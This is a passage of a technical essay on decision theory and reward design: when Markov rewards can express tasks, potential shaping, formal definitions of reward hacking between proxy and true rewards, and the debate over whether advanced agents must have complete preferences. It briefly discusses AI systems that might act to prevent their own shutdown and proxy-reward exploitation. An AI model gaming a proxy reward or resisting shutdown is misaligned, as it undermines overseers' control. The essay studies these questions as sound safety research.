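- it is willing to accept a contract exactly when it is willing to reject the same contract with all signs reversed;
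- sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts are acceptable;
- a contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and one that is certain to lose is not.

There is then a unique set of probabilities such that the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. The acceptable contracts form a convex cone, as in Bewley's theory, but here the cone and its mirror image fill the whole space, so the boundary between them must be a hyperplane. Its normal vector gives the probabilities. For example, an agent with a prior of 2/3 on world 1 prefers C = (10, 1) to A = (2, 2) because it would accept the contract C − A = (8, −1), whose expected reward is 5.

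The axioms don't determine what the agent does when the expected reward is zero. For example, an agent that is certain of world 1 and uses world 2 only to break ties satisfies all the axioms but violates continuity. The probabilities therefore determine the agent's preference between contracts with different expected rewards, but not necessarily how it ranks contracts with equal expected rewards.

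Sunehag and Hutter extend the theorem to actions that affect what happens. They give each action its own environment and imagine that the agent sees one event from each. Preferring action 1 with contract x to action 2 with contract y means accepting a contract that pays xᵢ − yⱼ if the first environment produces event i and the second produces event j. The theorem gives a probability for each pair of events, and summing over the events in one environment gives the distribution for the other environment's action. Choosing a whole policy at the start is a single choice of this kind. The agent therefore ranks policies by expected total reward, using probabilities of future observations given its actions.

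This requires the agent to have preferences under every possible reward structure. Sunehag and Hutter mention a cleaning robot that gains reward for collecting dust and loses it for falling down the stairs. They accept that an agent with only one such task may manage without probabilities. For example, someone choosing between two equally good pizzas at the same low price needs only an opinion about which company delivers on time more often.

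With infinitely many possible events, the axioms also allow an agent that considers only a contract's long-run average payment and gives each event probability zero. Sunehag and Hutter exclude such agents by requiring that an agent's decision stay the same if we cancel all payments far enough down the list of events. If the events are environments and a contract lists a policy's total reward in each, the remaining agents maximise a weighted sum of these totals, as AIXI does.

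The same choices can also come from maximising relative reward, the share of the best possible reward that a policy obtains. Suppose the best possible rewards in two environments are 10 and 1. Equal weights on the rewards themselves lead to the same choice as weights of 10/11 and 1/11 on the shares. As in Savage's theory, a change in the unit of utility can be offset by a change in the probabilities. Here, though, the two descriptions can lead to different choices after the agent learns something, because the best reward still available changes.

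### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. This became known as the reward hypothesis. Abel and colleagues tested it for Markov rewards by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward function. They allow Alice to state the task in three ways:

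- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must make all of these policies optimal and every other policy worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every other policy.
- **A partial ordering over policies.** The values of the policies must agree with every comparison in the ordering.
- **A partial ordering over trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions of fixed length, and its discounted total reward must agree with the ordering.

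They prove that for each way of stating a task, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward fits. A robot that alternates between two rooms, whatever it does in them, is enough to show this. In each room it can sweep (action 1) or mop (action 2). Let V(1, 2) be the value of sweeping room 1 and mopping room 2, and so on. The robot's choices don't affect how often it visits each room, so if it starts in room 1 and γ = 1/2, the discounted visits are 4/3 for room 1 and 2/3 for room 2. Hence

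V(i, j) = (4/3) · R(room 1, i) + (2/3) · R(room 2, j).

The values of the rooms simply add up, which implies that

V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) = V(1, 2) + V(2, 1).

Suppose Alice wants the robot to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which. V(1, 2) and V(2, 1) would both have to be larger than V(1, 1) and V(2, 2). That would make the right side of the equation larger than the left, so no Markov reward expresses her task. The same reasoning applies to trajectories that visit each room once.

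The looser version, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, can express some tasks that the stricter version can't. If every policy except mopping both rooms is acceptable, a reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping gives the three acceptable policies values of 2, 4/3 and 2/3, and the unacceptable one a value of 0. But if the acceptable policies must have equal values, the equation forces the unacceptable one to have that value too.

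Alice's original task remains impossible even if the robot's actions affect where it goes. We can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, never making it worse. Suppose sweeping room 1 and mopping room 2 is optimal. If we start from the opposite arrangement, the first change gives a policy that does the same thing in both rooms. That policy is at least as good as the opposite arrangement, so the two arrangements can't both beat it.

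Of the 24 strict rankings of the robot's four policies, the equation allows only 8. It requires the best and worst policies to be opposites, meaning that they differ in both rooms. Cancellation imposed the same condition on the forager's four programs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study a similar case in which the action determines the next state. In the robot's terms, sweeping always leads to room 1 and mopping to room 2, the robot starts in a random room, and γ is again 1/2. Its visit counts now imply that

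V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) = 1.5 · V(1, 2) + 0.5 · V(2, 1).

Skalse and colleagues find that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 rankings. None of the 12 puts both of Alice's policies above the others.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* left a general description of the inexpressible tasks to future work. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives one for sets of optimal policies. A set of policies can be the optimal set of a Markov reward if and only if it consists of every policy, deterministic or randomised, that chooses only from a fixed, non-empty set of permitted actions in each state. This rules out "always go in the same direction" in a grid, because a policy that mixes two permitted directions would also be optimal. It also means that an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors cannot be the only optimal policy.

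### An algorithm for finding the reward

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. For an ordering over policies, the algorithm first calculates each policy's visit counts. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these counts, so each comparison between policies becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm requires a strictly better policy's value to be higher by at least ε, which rules out setting all rewards to zero. Linear programming can then find the rewards.

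Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to compare them with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If every acceptable policy is better than every neighbour, it is also better than all the other unacceptable policies. Any of those can be improved one state at a time until it becomes an optimal policy, which must be acceptable, so it must become a neighbour along the way. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but only eight differ from any given policy in a single state.

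The algorithms run in polynomial time, provided that rewards can take any numerical value. The problem becomes NP-hard if rewards must come from a fixed finite set.

The experiments used 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. They could express more sets under the looser version of the task, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. These were artificial tasks, so the results don't measure how often a designer would want something Markov rewards can't express.

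Another experiment used the grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. Only two policies, both very cautious, were acceptable. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them when it used the reward that the linear program had designed. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the policy it learned fell slightly short of matching an acceptable one on average. This difference is unsurprising, since the designed reward already contains detailed information about the acceptable policies.

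Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. Alice therefore needs to know which environment Bob will act in when she chooses a reward.

### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues criticise this way of defining a goal, although Abel and Dabney worked on both papers. If a goal is a set or ordering of policies in a known environment, an agent could achieve it just by following the policy in its definition, which would take little intelligence. This definition also allows preferences between policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can express these preferences, but it is hard to see why anyone would have them.

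They instead define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions over finite histories. A history is a sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and an action. The definition does not include the environment, which only determines how likely each history is under each policy. If the preference relation satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history can be assigned a utility u. These axioms alone are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history, because the reward for a new transition can be the change in u.

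For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Let tA be the distribution A with the transition t added at the start of each history. The axiom requires each transition t to have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

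If we write this in terms of u and multiply by 1 + γ(t), we get

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

So adding t at the start of any two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). For example, if A and B have utilities 6 and 2 and γ(t) = 1/2, then the utility of tA must be 2 higher than that of tB.

If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of the history that contains only t, the equation becomes u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A). This is the usual formula for discounted reward, with r as the Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when preferences over histories have this form. The discount may vary between transitions, so the theorem covers tasks that end, tasks with constant discounting, and tasks without discounting.

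Alice's goal violates the new axiom. She prefers that the robot mop room 2 if it swept room 1, and sweep room 2 if it mopped room 1. Under the equation, the first preference requires mopping room 2 to have higher utility on its own than sweeping it, and the second requires the opposite. We can solve the problem by letting the state record what the robot did in the previous room, so that a Markov reward function can reward it for doing something different in the next one.

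*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* proves a related result with a memoryless axiom, under which adding the same transition to the start of two futures doesn't change which is better. This gives a reward and a multiplier for each transition. A plain sum of rewards also requires an additivity axiom. Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom with a discount of 1 is equivalent to additivity, given the other four axioms.

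Even with all five axioms, the ordering over policies may be incomplete. Bowling and colleagues assume that the agent weakly prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, it weakly prefers the histories the first has produced so far to those the second has produced. Suppose that, without discounting, one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while another earns 0.5 once and then nothing. The first policy's total alternates between 1 and 0, and the second's stays at 0.5. Neither total stays above the other permanently, so the policies are unranked, although the agent can rank any two finite histories.

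The theorem also makes a strong assumption, that the agent can rank histories its environment can never produce, much as Savage's agent must rank acts that nobody could perform. The benefit is that the same preferences apply in every environment, so Alice doesn't need to know in advance where Bob will act.

### Constraints and attitudes to risk

Many goals that engineers use violate these axioms. Suppose a taxi must earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. Consider three policies, with earnings listed first and safety second: X = (2, 0), Y = (3, −1) and Z = (0, 2). X is better than Y because Y breaks the safety rule. Mixing each equally with Z gives (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5). Both mixtures obey the rule, and the one with Y earns more, so the preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such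 goals can violate continuity too.

They also discuss an agent that dislikes variance. It receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Suppose it ranks policies by their average total minus three times the variance. Always adding 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The best policy is to add whichever number the agent didn't receive, which guarantees a total of 1 and so scores 1. This policy depends on the first reward, so the agent can't follow it if its state leaves that reward out.

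Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their new axiom and suggest including the first reward in the state. A Markov reward can then make the right policy optimal, but it still can't reproduce the rest of the ordering. The agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but it also prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. These preferences violate independence, so no reward function reproduces the full ordering, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

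Some other goals require only the extra memory. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) mentions the goal of keeping a total within a range. If the range is 8 to 10, a reward of 3 helps an agent that has 6 and harms one that has 9. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods that handle such goals by adding the total so far, which it calls the stock, to the state. It also shows that when preferences satisfy the first four axioms, the fifth is equivalent to a condition on the utility function alone.

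### Optimal policies without a reward

An agent may have a best policy even if no reward expresses its preferences. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study tasks with a fixed number of steps. The agent ranks distributions over complete trajectories, and a policy is optimal if it is best after every history that can occur. Because the reward may depend on the whole history, some reward expresses the agent's preferences exactly when they satisfy all four standard axioms.

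An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist if the preferences over possible trajectories are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency requires that if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with C is at least as good as A mixed with C in the same way. Independence also requires the converse, that if B's mixture is at least as good as A's, then B is at least as good as A.

The proof works backwards. At the last step, the agent picks the best action for each possible history. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of histories whose best continuations are already known. By consistency, replacing any continuation with the best one never makes the mixture worse, so the agent can again pick the best action. Repeating this back to the first step gives a deterministic optimal policy.

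Without consistency, the argument can fail even for a complete and transitive ordering. In one of their examples, an action is good if the task is certain to have begun in a particular way, and bad otherwise. Chance affects how the task begins, so the best plan at the start is never to use the action. But if the task does begin that way, the agent should then use it, so no policy is optimal at both points.

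Lexicographic preferences, like those of the tie-breaking agents described earlier, satisfy consistency but not continuity. Suppose a delivery robot cares first about its probability of avoiding a collision and uses the number of parcels delivered only to break ties. Staying in the garage gives (1, 0), driving carefully gives (1, 5), and hurrying gives (0.9, 20). The robot ranks driving carefully first, then staying, then hurrying.

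A single reward can reproduce the robot's best policy, and even its ranking of the three policies, but not its ranking of all their mixtures. Suppose we combine the two numbers into one reward by giving each parcel a value of 0.001. Staying then scores 1, careful driving 1.005 and hurrying 0.92, which is the right order. But a policy that hurries with probability 0.01 and otherwise drives carefully scores about 1.004, so it ranks above staying in the garage, even though the robot prefers staying. If we give the parcels a smaller value, the same problem appears with a smaller chance of hurrying.

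In another example from Colaço Carr and colleagues, an agent ranks any plan with a chance of disaster below every safe plan, and ranks risky plans only by how likely disaster is. Suppose one safe plan is better than another. If we mix each with the same disastrous plan in the same proportion, the two mixtures tie because disaster is equally likely in both. This tie violates independence but not consistency.

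They also show that an agent with limited memory can follow an optimal policy only if any two possible histories of the same length that it cannot tell apart share an optimal action.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for decision processes with lexicographic goals, but lists reliable comparison of suboptimal policies as one advantage of a single numerical utility. Several rewards can also express a task without a lexicographic order between them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of Markov rewards. For example, counting the robot's sweeping and mopping separately and requiring a minimum amount of each selects Alice's two policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra flexibility requires violating at least one of their axioms.

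### Changes of reward that keep the ordering

If some reward function does reproduce an ordering, others will too. The best-known way of finding them is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines it, the new reward is

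R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every other term cancels. The agent cannot affect its starting state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the ordering stays the same.

For example, take the robot that goes to room 1 after sweeping and to room 2 after mopping, and give room 1 a potential of 2 and room 2 a potential of 0:

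| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep room 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mop room 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sweep room 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mop room 2 | 1 | 1 |

V(1, 1), V(1, 2), V(2, 2) and V(2, 1) were 1, 1, 3 and 5, and are now 0, 0, 2 and 4. Each has fallen by 1, the average potential of the two starting rooms. The most rewarding single step has changed from mopping room 1 to sweeping room 2, so single-step rewards can be misleading about what an agent values.

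Two other changes keep the ordering: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and redistributing reward among an action's possible next states without changing the average. If an action leads equally often to two squares, a reward of 4 in one and 0 in the other is equivalent to a reward of 2 in both. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two rewards give the same ordering of policies if and only if these three kinds of change can turn one into the other. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate had proved this earlier.

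Preferences over histories determine the reward more precisely than preferences over policies do. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the reward is unique up to a positive factor, which rules out potential shaping. Their agent compares histories that stop after finitely many steps. Over n steps, the rewards added by shaping sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the history stops and can change the ranking. An ordering over policies that continue forever contains no such comparisons.

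We can change the reward much more freely if we need to preserve only the optimal policies, rather than the whole ordering. Suppose an agent takes just one of three actions, with rewards (3, 2, 1). The rewards (3, 1, 2) and (3, −50, 2.9) keep the first action optimal but reverse the order of the other two. To preserve the whole ordering in a one-step problem, including the ranking of mixtures, we can only multiply the rewards by a positive constant and add a constant, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. This allows (5, 4, 3) and (6, 4, 2), but not (3, 2, 0).

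*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the original reward, it also leaves the whole ordering unchanged. If the original reward is zero, all policies are optimal. They must remain optimal after we add F, so F gives them all the same value and cannot reorder them. An addition that keeps the best action for only some rewards can change the ordering. With three actions, adding (0, −1, 1) to the rewards (3, 2, 1) gives (3, 1, 2), which keeps the first action best but swaps the other two. Adding it to (1, 2, 1.5) gives (1, 1, 2.5), which changes the best action.

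*STARC* (2023) uses these results to measure how different two rewards are. It converts each reward to a standard form, which is the same for rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution, and then adjusts for scale. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they give the same ordering of policies.

### Rewards that never rank policies oppositely

Two rewards might give different orderings without contradicting each other. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they strictly rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count as disagreement. They are interested in the case where an agent optimises a proxy, an imperfect version of the reward the designer cares about.

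Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each is worth 1. If a proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, a deterministic policy that scores higher on the proxy than another is never worth less overall. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the attic is worth 1 and the other two together are worth 2.

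Randomising makes the first proxy hackable as well. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if two rewards in a finite Markov decision process never rank any two policies oppositely, counting all policies that can randomise in each state, then either the rewards give the same ordering or one of them ranks all policies equally.

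The proof uses the fact that value is linear in the visit counts. Each reward has a direction in the space of visit counts in which value rises fastest. If these directions differ for two rewards, we can move so that value rises under one and falls under the other. Such a move is always possible when the set of policies contains every small variation on some randomised policy. Restricting attention to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't rule it out.

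For the robot that moves to room 1 after sweeping and to room 2 after mopping, the reward function has four numbers. Changing the two potentials or the scale doesn't affect the ordering, which removes three degrees of freedom, so each ordering over all randomised policies corresponds to a direction in a plane, or a point on a circle. Each pair of deterministic policies ties at two opposite points of the circle. The six pairs give 12 points, which divide the circle into 12 arcs, one for each possible strict ranking of the deterministic policies. The agent's ranking of these four policies determines only which arc contains its reward, while its ranking of the randomised policies determines the exact point. If the robot instead alternates between rooms regardless of its actions, some of the 12 points coincide and only 8 arcs remain.

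A reward at the end of an arc produces one tie but never contradicts the ranking given by rewards inside the arc. This illustrates another of their theorems. For any reward and any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, there is a second reward that orders the policies differently, doesn't rank them all equally, and never directly contradicts the first reward's ordering.

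Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies oppositely, even if no learning algorithm would ever find those policies. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it matters little that its proxy reward ignores this possibility. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the one that is optimal for a learned reward. It proves that, under its assumptions, the learned and true rewards don't rank these two oppositely. This is much easier to achieve than agreement on all policies, but the rewards may still disagree about other pairs.

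### Agents that prefer to randomise

Some widely used learning algorithms add an entropy bonus for randomness to the expected reward. The resulting policy favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. With one-step rewards of (3, 2, 1) and an entropy weight of 1, it chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With rewards of (3, 1, 2), the last two probabilities swap. We can therefore infer from the policy how the agent ranks the actions it usually avoids, which we could not do if it always took the best action. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reports that, if we know an agent follows this rule and how large its bonus is, its behaviour determines its reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, which is enough to recover its whole ordering of policies by expected reward.

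However, these agents violate independence. Under expected utility, a mixture can't be better than its best part, but with the bonus included, the random policy scores about 3.41 while taking the best action for certain scores 3. To handle this, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the standard axioms only to randomness in the environment and treats the agent's own randomising separately. For deterministic policies, two of its axioms give a reward and a discount that may depend on the state and action. These axioms don't determine the value of policies that randomise later, so the paper assumes the same formula applies to them.

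## The dispute over completeness, 2018 to 2026

Most of the theorems described so far assume that the agent's ordering is complete. Anyone who uses them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave has to defend that assumption, because designers could build a system whose ordering is incomplete. The usual defence of such axioms is that violating them sometimes leaves an agent worse off than it needed to be. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have argued about whether this defence works for completeness.

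### Demski's case for complete class theorems

*Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) compares complete class theorems with two older arguments, the money pump and the Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, an agent that gives heads and tails a probability of 0.6 each will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1.

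Demski agrees that both arguments have practical uses. Imagining bets can help people put numbers on their beliefs, and someone who keeps switching between three flavours of ice cream will never get any. But he objects that believing something isn't the same as being willing to bet on it, and that both arguments rely on hypothetical games. He had earlier derived all of decision theory from the two arguments, but found the result unsatisfying.

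With a complete class theorem, we can criticise the decision itself. If an agent is about to follow a dominated policy, we can show it a better one. Demski describes this as pointing out irrationality by helping the agent instead of exploiting it.

The standard theorem assumes probabilities and utilities from the start, which is awkward if the aim is to justify them. Demski tries to replace each assumption:

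| Assumption | Replacement | How fully Demski argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Each observation has a known probability in each world | Errors of observation become part of the world | Fully |
| Each world has numerical utilities | A ranking within each world, plus the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Fully, given that theorem's axioms |
| Independence | Coin flips become part of the world | Sketch |
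| Continuity | A theorem by Marcus Pivato | Sketch |
| Mixed policies have known probabilities | The coins themselves | Sketch |

The first step is the one that turned the forager's two worlds into four. Demski apologised for covering the last three rows so briefly and said that a detailed account was in preparation.

The independence step works for simple violations. Suppose an agent prefers soup to salad, but would rather have salad on heads and bread on tails than soup on heads and bread on tails. Once the coin is part of the world, the soup plan is better on heads and the same on tails, so the agent has chosen a dominated policy.

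Allais's example, from the first section, is harder. If each ticket is a separate world, the certain $2,400 is better on ticket 1, the gamble is better on tickets 2 to 34, and the two are equal on the rest. The same is true when both options pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100. Neither option dominates the other, so someone who takes the certain money in the first choice and the gamble in the second violates independence without choosing anything inadmissible. We have to assume Savage's sure-thing principle to exclude this pattern.

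Pivato's theorem doesn't remove the need for that assumption, because it applies to separable preferences, which already ignore the places where two options agree. Its advantage is that it gives numerical utilities without assuming continuity. Some of these utilities may be infinite, so Demski suggests using the surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities.

### Thornley's objection

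All these steps assume a complete ranking within each world. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that this assumption leaves a gap in a common argument about AI. Proponents of that argument cite theorems to show that an agent will sometimes follow a dominated policy unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. They conclude that sufficiently advanced agents will be expected utility maximisers, because such agents will avoid dominated policies.

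Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker start from axioms and don't mention dominated policies. Dutch books constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Complete class theorems do concern dominated policies, but they assume that the agent's preferences in each world are complete and transitive, so they can't show what happens to agents without such preferences. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, published in 2026, contains a similar objection.

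Suppose X is a Fabergé egg, X+ is the same egg plus a dollar, and Y is the agent's long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers X+ to X but has no preference between Y and either of them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. We can't treat it as indifference, because Y would then have the same utility as both X and X+, but X+ must have a higher utility than X. Without numerical utilities, we can't form the utility vectors that the hyperplane argument requires.

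Bewley's agent also has gaps in its preferences, but they come from having several priors. Its utilities within each world are precise, so the complete class theorem still applies to it. Thornley's agent has a gap even when it knows which world is actual.

### Trading without a complete ordering

We might still be able to show that gaps are costly by considering a series of trades. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms of expected utility in this way. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so the argument for completeness matters most. Consider two decision trees:

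| | Agent starts with | First offer | Second offer, if it accepts the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | X+ | Swap for Y | Swap for X |
| Tree 2 | X | Swap for Y | Swap for X+ |

In tree 1, the agent's preferences allow it to swap X+ for Y and then Y for X, leaving it with X when it could have kept X+. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to take an option worse than one it has turned down. After giving up X+, it refuses X and keeps Y. This is consistent with its preferences, because it has none between Y and X.

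If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices, the rule never forces it to act against a preference. Suppose the agent has given up an option P, and the rule excludes Q because Q is worse than P. The rule would conflict with the agent's preferences only if the remaining option, R, were worse than Q. By transitivity, R would then also be worse than P, so the agent would have foreseen that both Q and R were worse than P and would have kept P.

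In tree 2, the mistake is to keep X, which the agent can do without having turned down anything better. Thornley addresses this case in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) by describing the agent with several utility functions. His "Caprice Rule" excludes any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. In either tree, it can end up with X+ or Y, but not X.

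### Replies about swaps and transitivity

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that completeness was easy to add. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump. Thornley answered that his own rule blocks such pumps, and other readers pointed out that an agent without a preference needn't accept a swap.

Yudkowsky also asked for an example of a powerful agent that isn't dominated and that we can't view as Bayesian. Without one, he thought, Thornley's objection was like saying that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock because a rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that we can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. An agent with the preferences above over X, X+ and Y can be as powerful as we like.

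A more difficult exchange concerned transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but has a preferential gap between tea and juice. Offered tea or juice, it may take juice, pay a penny to swap it for coffee, and pay another penny to swap the coffee for tea. It ends up two pennies poorer than if it had taken tea at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that foresees these trades will take tea at the start, because it knows that taking juice leads to tea minus two pennies.

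The same reader then suggested charging a penny for tea at the start. The agent still takes tea, because losing one penny is better than losing two. Yet it would sometimes choose juice if both were free and no trades followed, so it pays to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational but denied that it is dominated. He also came to doubt that advanced AI systems would always know their trades in advance, and accepted that the argument for transitivity might then work, though his main claim concerned only completeness.

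### Contracts that fill the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps has a reason to remove them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change it only if both prefer the new topping. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom and cannot rank anchovy against either, so the three toppings correspond to X+, X and Y. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract under which each sometimes gives up his veto, with the probabilities set so that they get anchovy as often as before.

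For example, suppose they would otherwise get mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 20%. If the contract changes this to 30%, 40% and 30%, David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 1.8 to 1.9. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with such gaps are unstable, because the agent gains by committing to more complete ones. They present the argument as informal and note that it can fail if the two people have different beliefs about which trades will come up.

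The essay was partly a response to Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down. A system with no preference between shutting down early and running for longer might not give up anything to prevent or cause its own shutdown. If such a system will fill in its missing preferences, the proposal may not work.

Thornley replied that the gain comes from the veto rule. If John and David foresee that mushroom can lead to anchovy and then pepperoni, the Caprice Rule already stops them from keeping mushroom. If they don't foresee it, they won't know they lost anything and will have no reason to change.

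That leaves a designer who looks ahead on behalf of a short-sighted agent. Even then, filling a gap need not help. Suppose the agent must choose X or Y, and that in half of all cases choosing Y would later give it X+, while in the other half choosing X would later give it Y+, an improved Y. If the agent chooses X with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

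Committing the agent to X or to Y makes no difference, because it changes only p. If the cases have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing Y reduces the figure to 0.4, but only foresight can reduce it to zero.

### Dominance when outcomes are uncertain

Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered by treating each choice as a lottery. If swapping X for Y gives only a 50% chance of a later offer of X+, the agent compares X with a lottery over X+ and Y. It may have no preference between them, in which case he thinks keeping X isn't a dominated choice.

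Jeremy Gillen disagreed in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, and the two discovered that they meant different things by "dominated". Gillen counted a policy as dominated if another does better in some world and never does worse, treating incomparable results as acceptable. Thornley replied that this relation can run in a circle. For example, consider three policies that lead to these results:

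| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | X+ | Y | X |
| G | X | X+ | Y |
| H | Y | X | X+ |

F beats G in world 1, and their results in the other worlds are incomparable. In the same way, G beats H in world 2 and H beats F in world 3. An agent that used Gillen's definition would therefore have cyclic preferences, even though all three policies give the same chances of X, X+ and Y if the worlds are equally likely.

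Gillen then changed his argument to keep the chance of Y fixed, as the pizza contract does. Suppose an agent in tree 2 keeps X half the time. Otherwise it swaps X for Y, and then keeps Y or takes X+ with equal probability. It ends up with X, Y and X+ with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If it always gave up X and then kept Y a quarter of the time, the probabilities would be 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The agent should pay a small fee for this change. But Gillen later realised that he had misread the Caprice Rule, which never lets the agent keep X in this tree, so an agent following the rule would gain nothing from the change.

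The disagreement about dominance also arises without any trades. Suppose a coin decides whether the agent chooses between X+ and Y (heads) or between X and Y (tails). Under the first plan, the agent takes Y on heads and X on tails. Under the second, it takes X+ on heads and Y on tails. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the results of the two plans. Yet each plan gives a 50% chance of Y, with a 50% chance of X under the first and of X+ under the second.

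Two principles in Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* conflict here. Under Stochastic Dominance, the agent must prefer the second plan because it gives the same chances of better final outcomes. Under Statewise Maximality, the agent need not rank the first plan lower, because the first plan is certain not to produce a worse result than the second. An agent that compares expected utility on several utility functions, all of which rank X+ above X, prefers the second plan.

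### Whether a plan completes the ordering

After withdrawing his money pump, Gillen argued that an agent following the Caprice Rule in effect picks one of the best available plans at random and carries it out. This protects it from money pumps, but he thought it also made the agent's behaviour indistinguishable from that of an agent with complete preferences. He meant that for any single sequence of the agent's actions, some utility function over outcomes would explain it.

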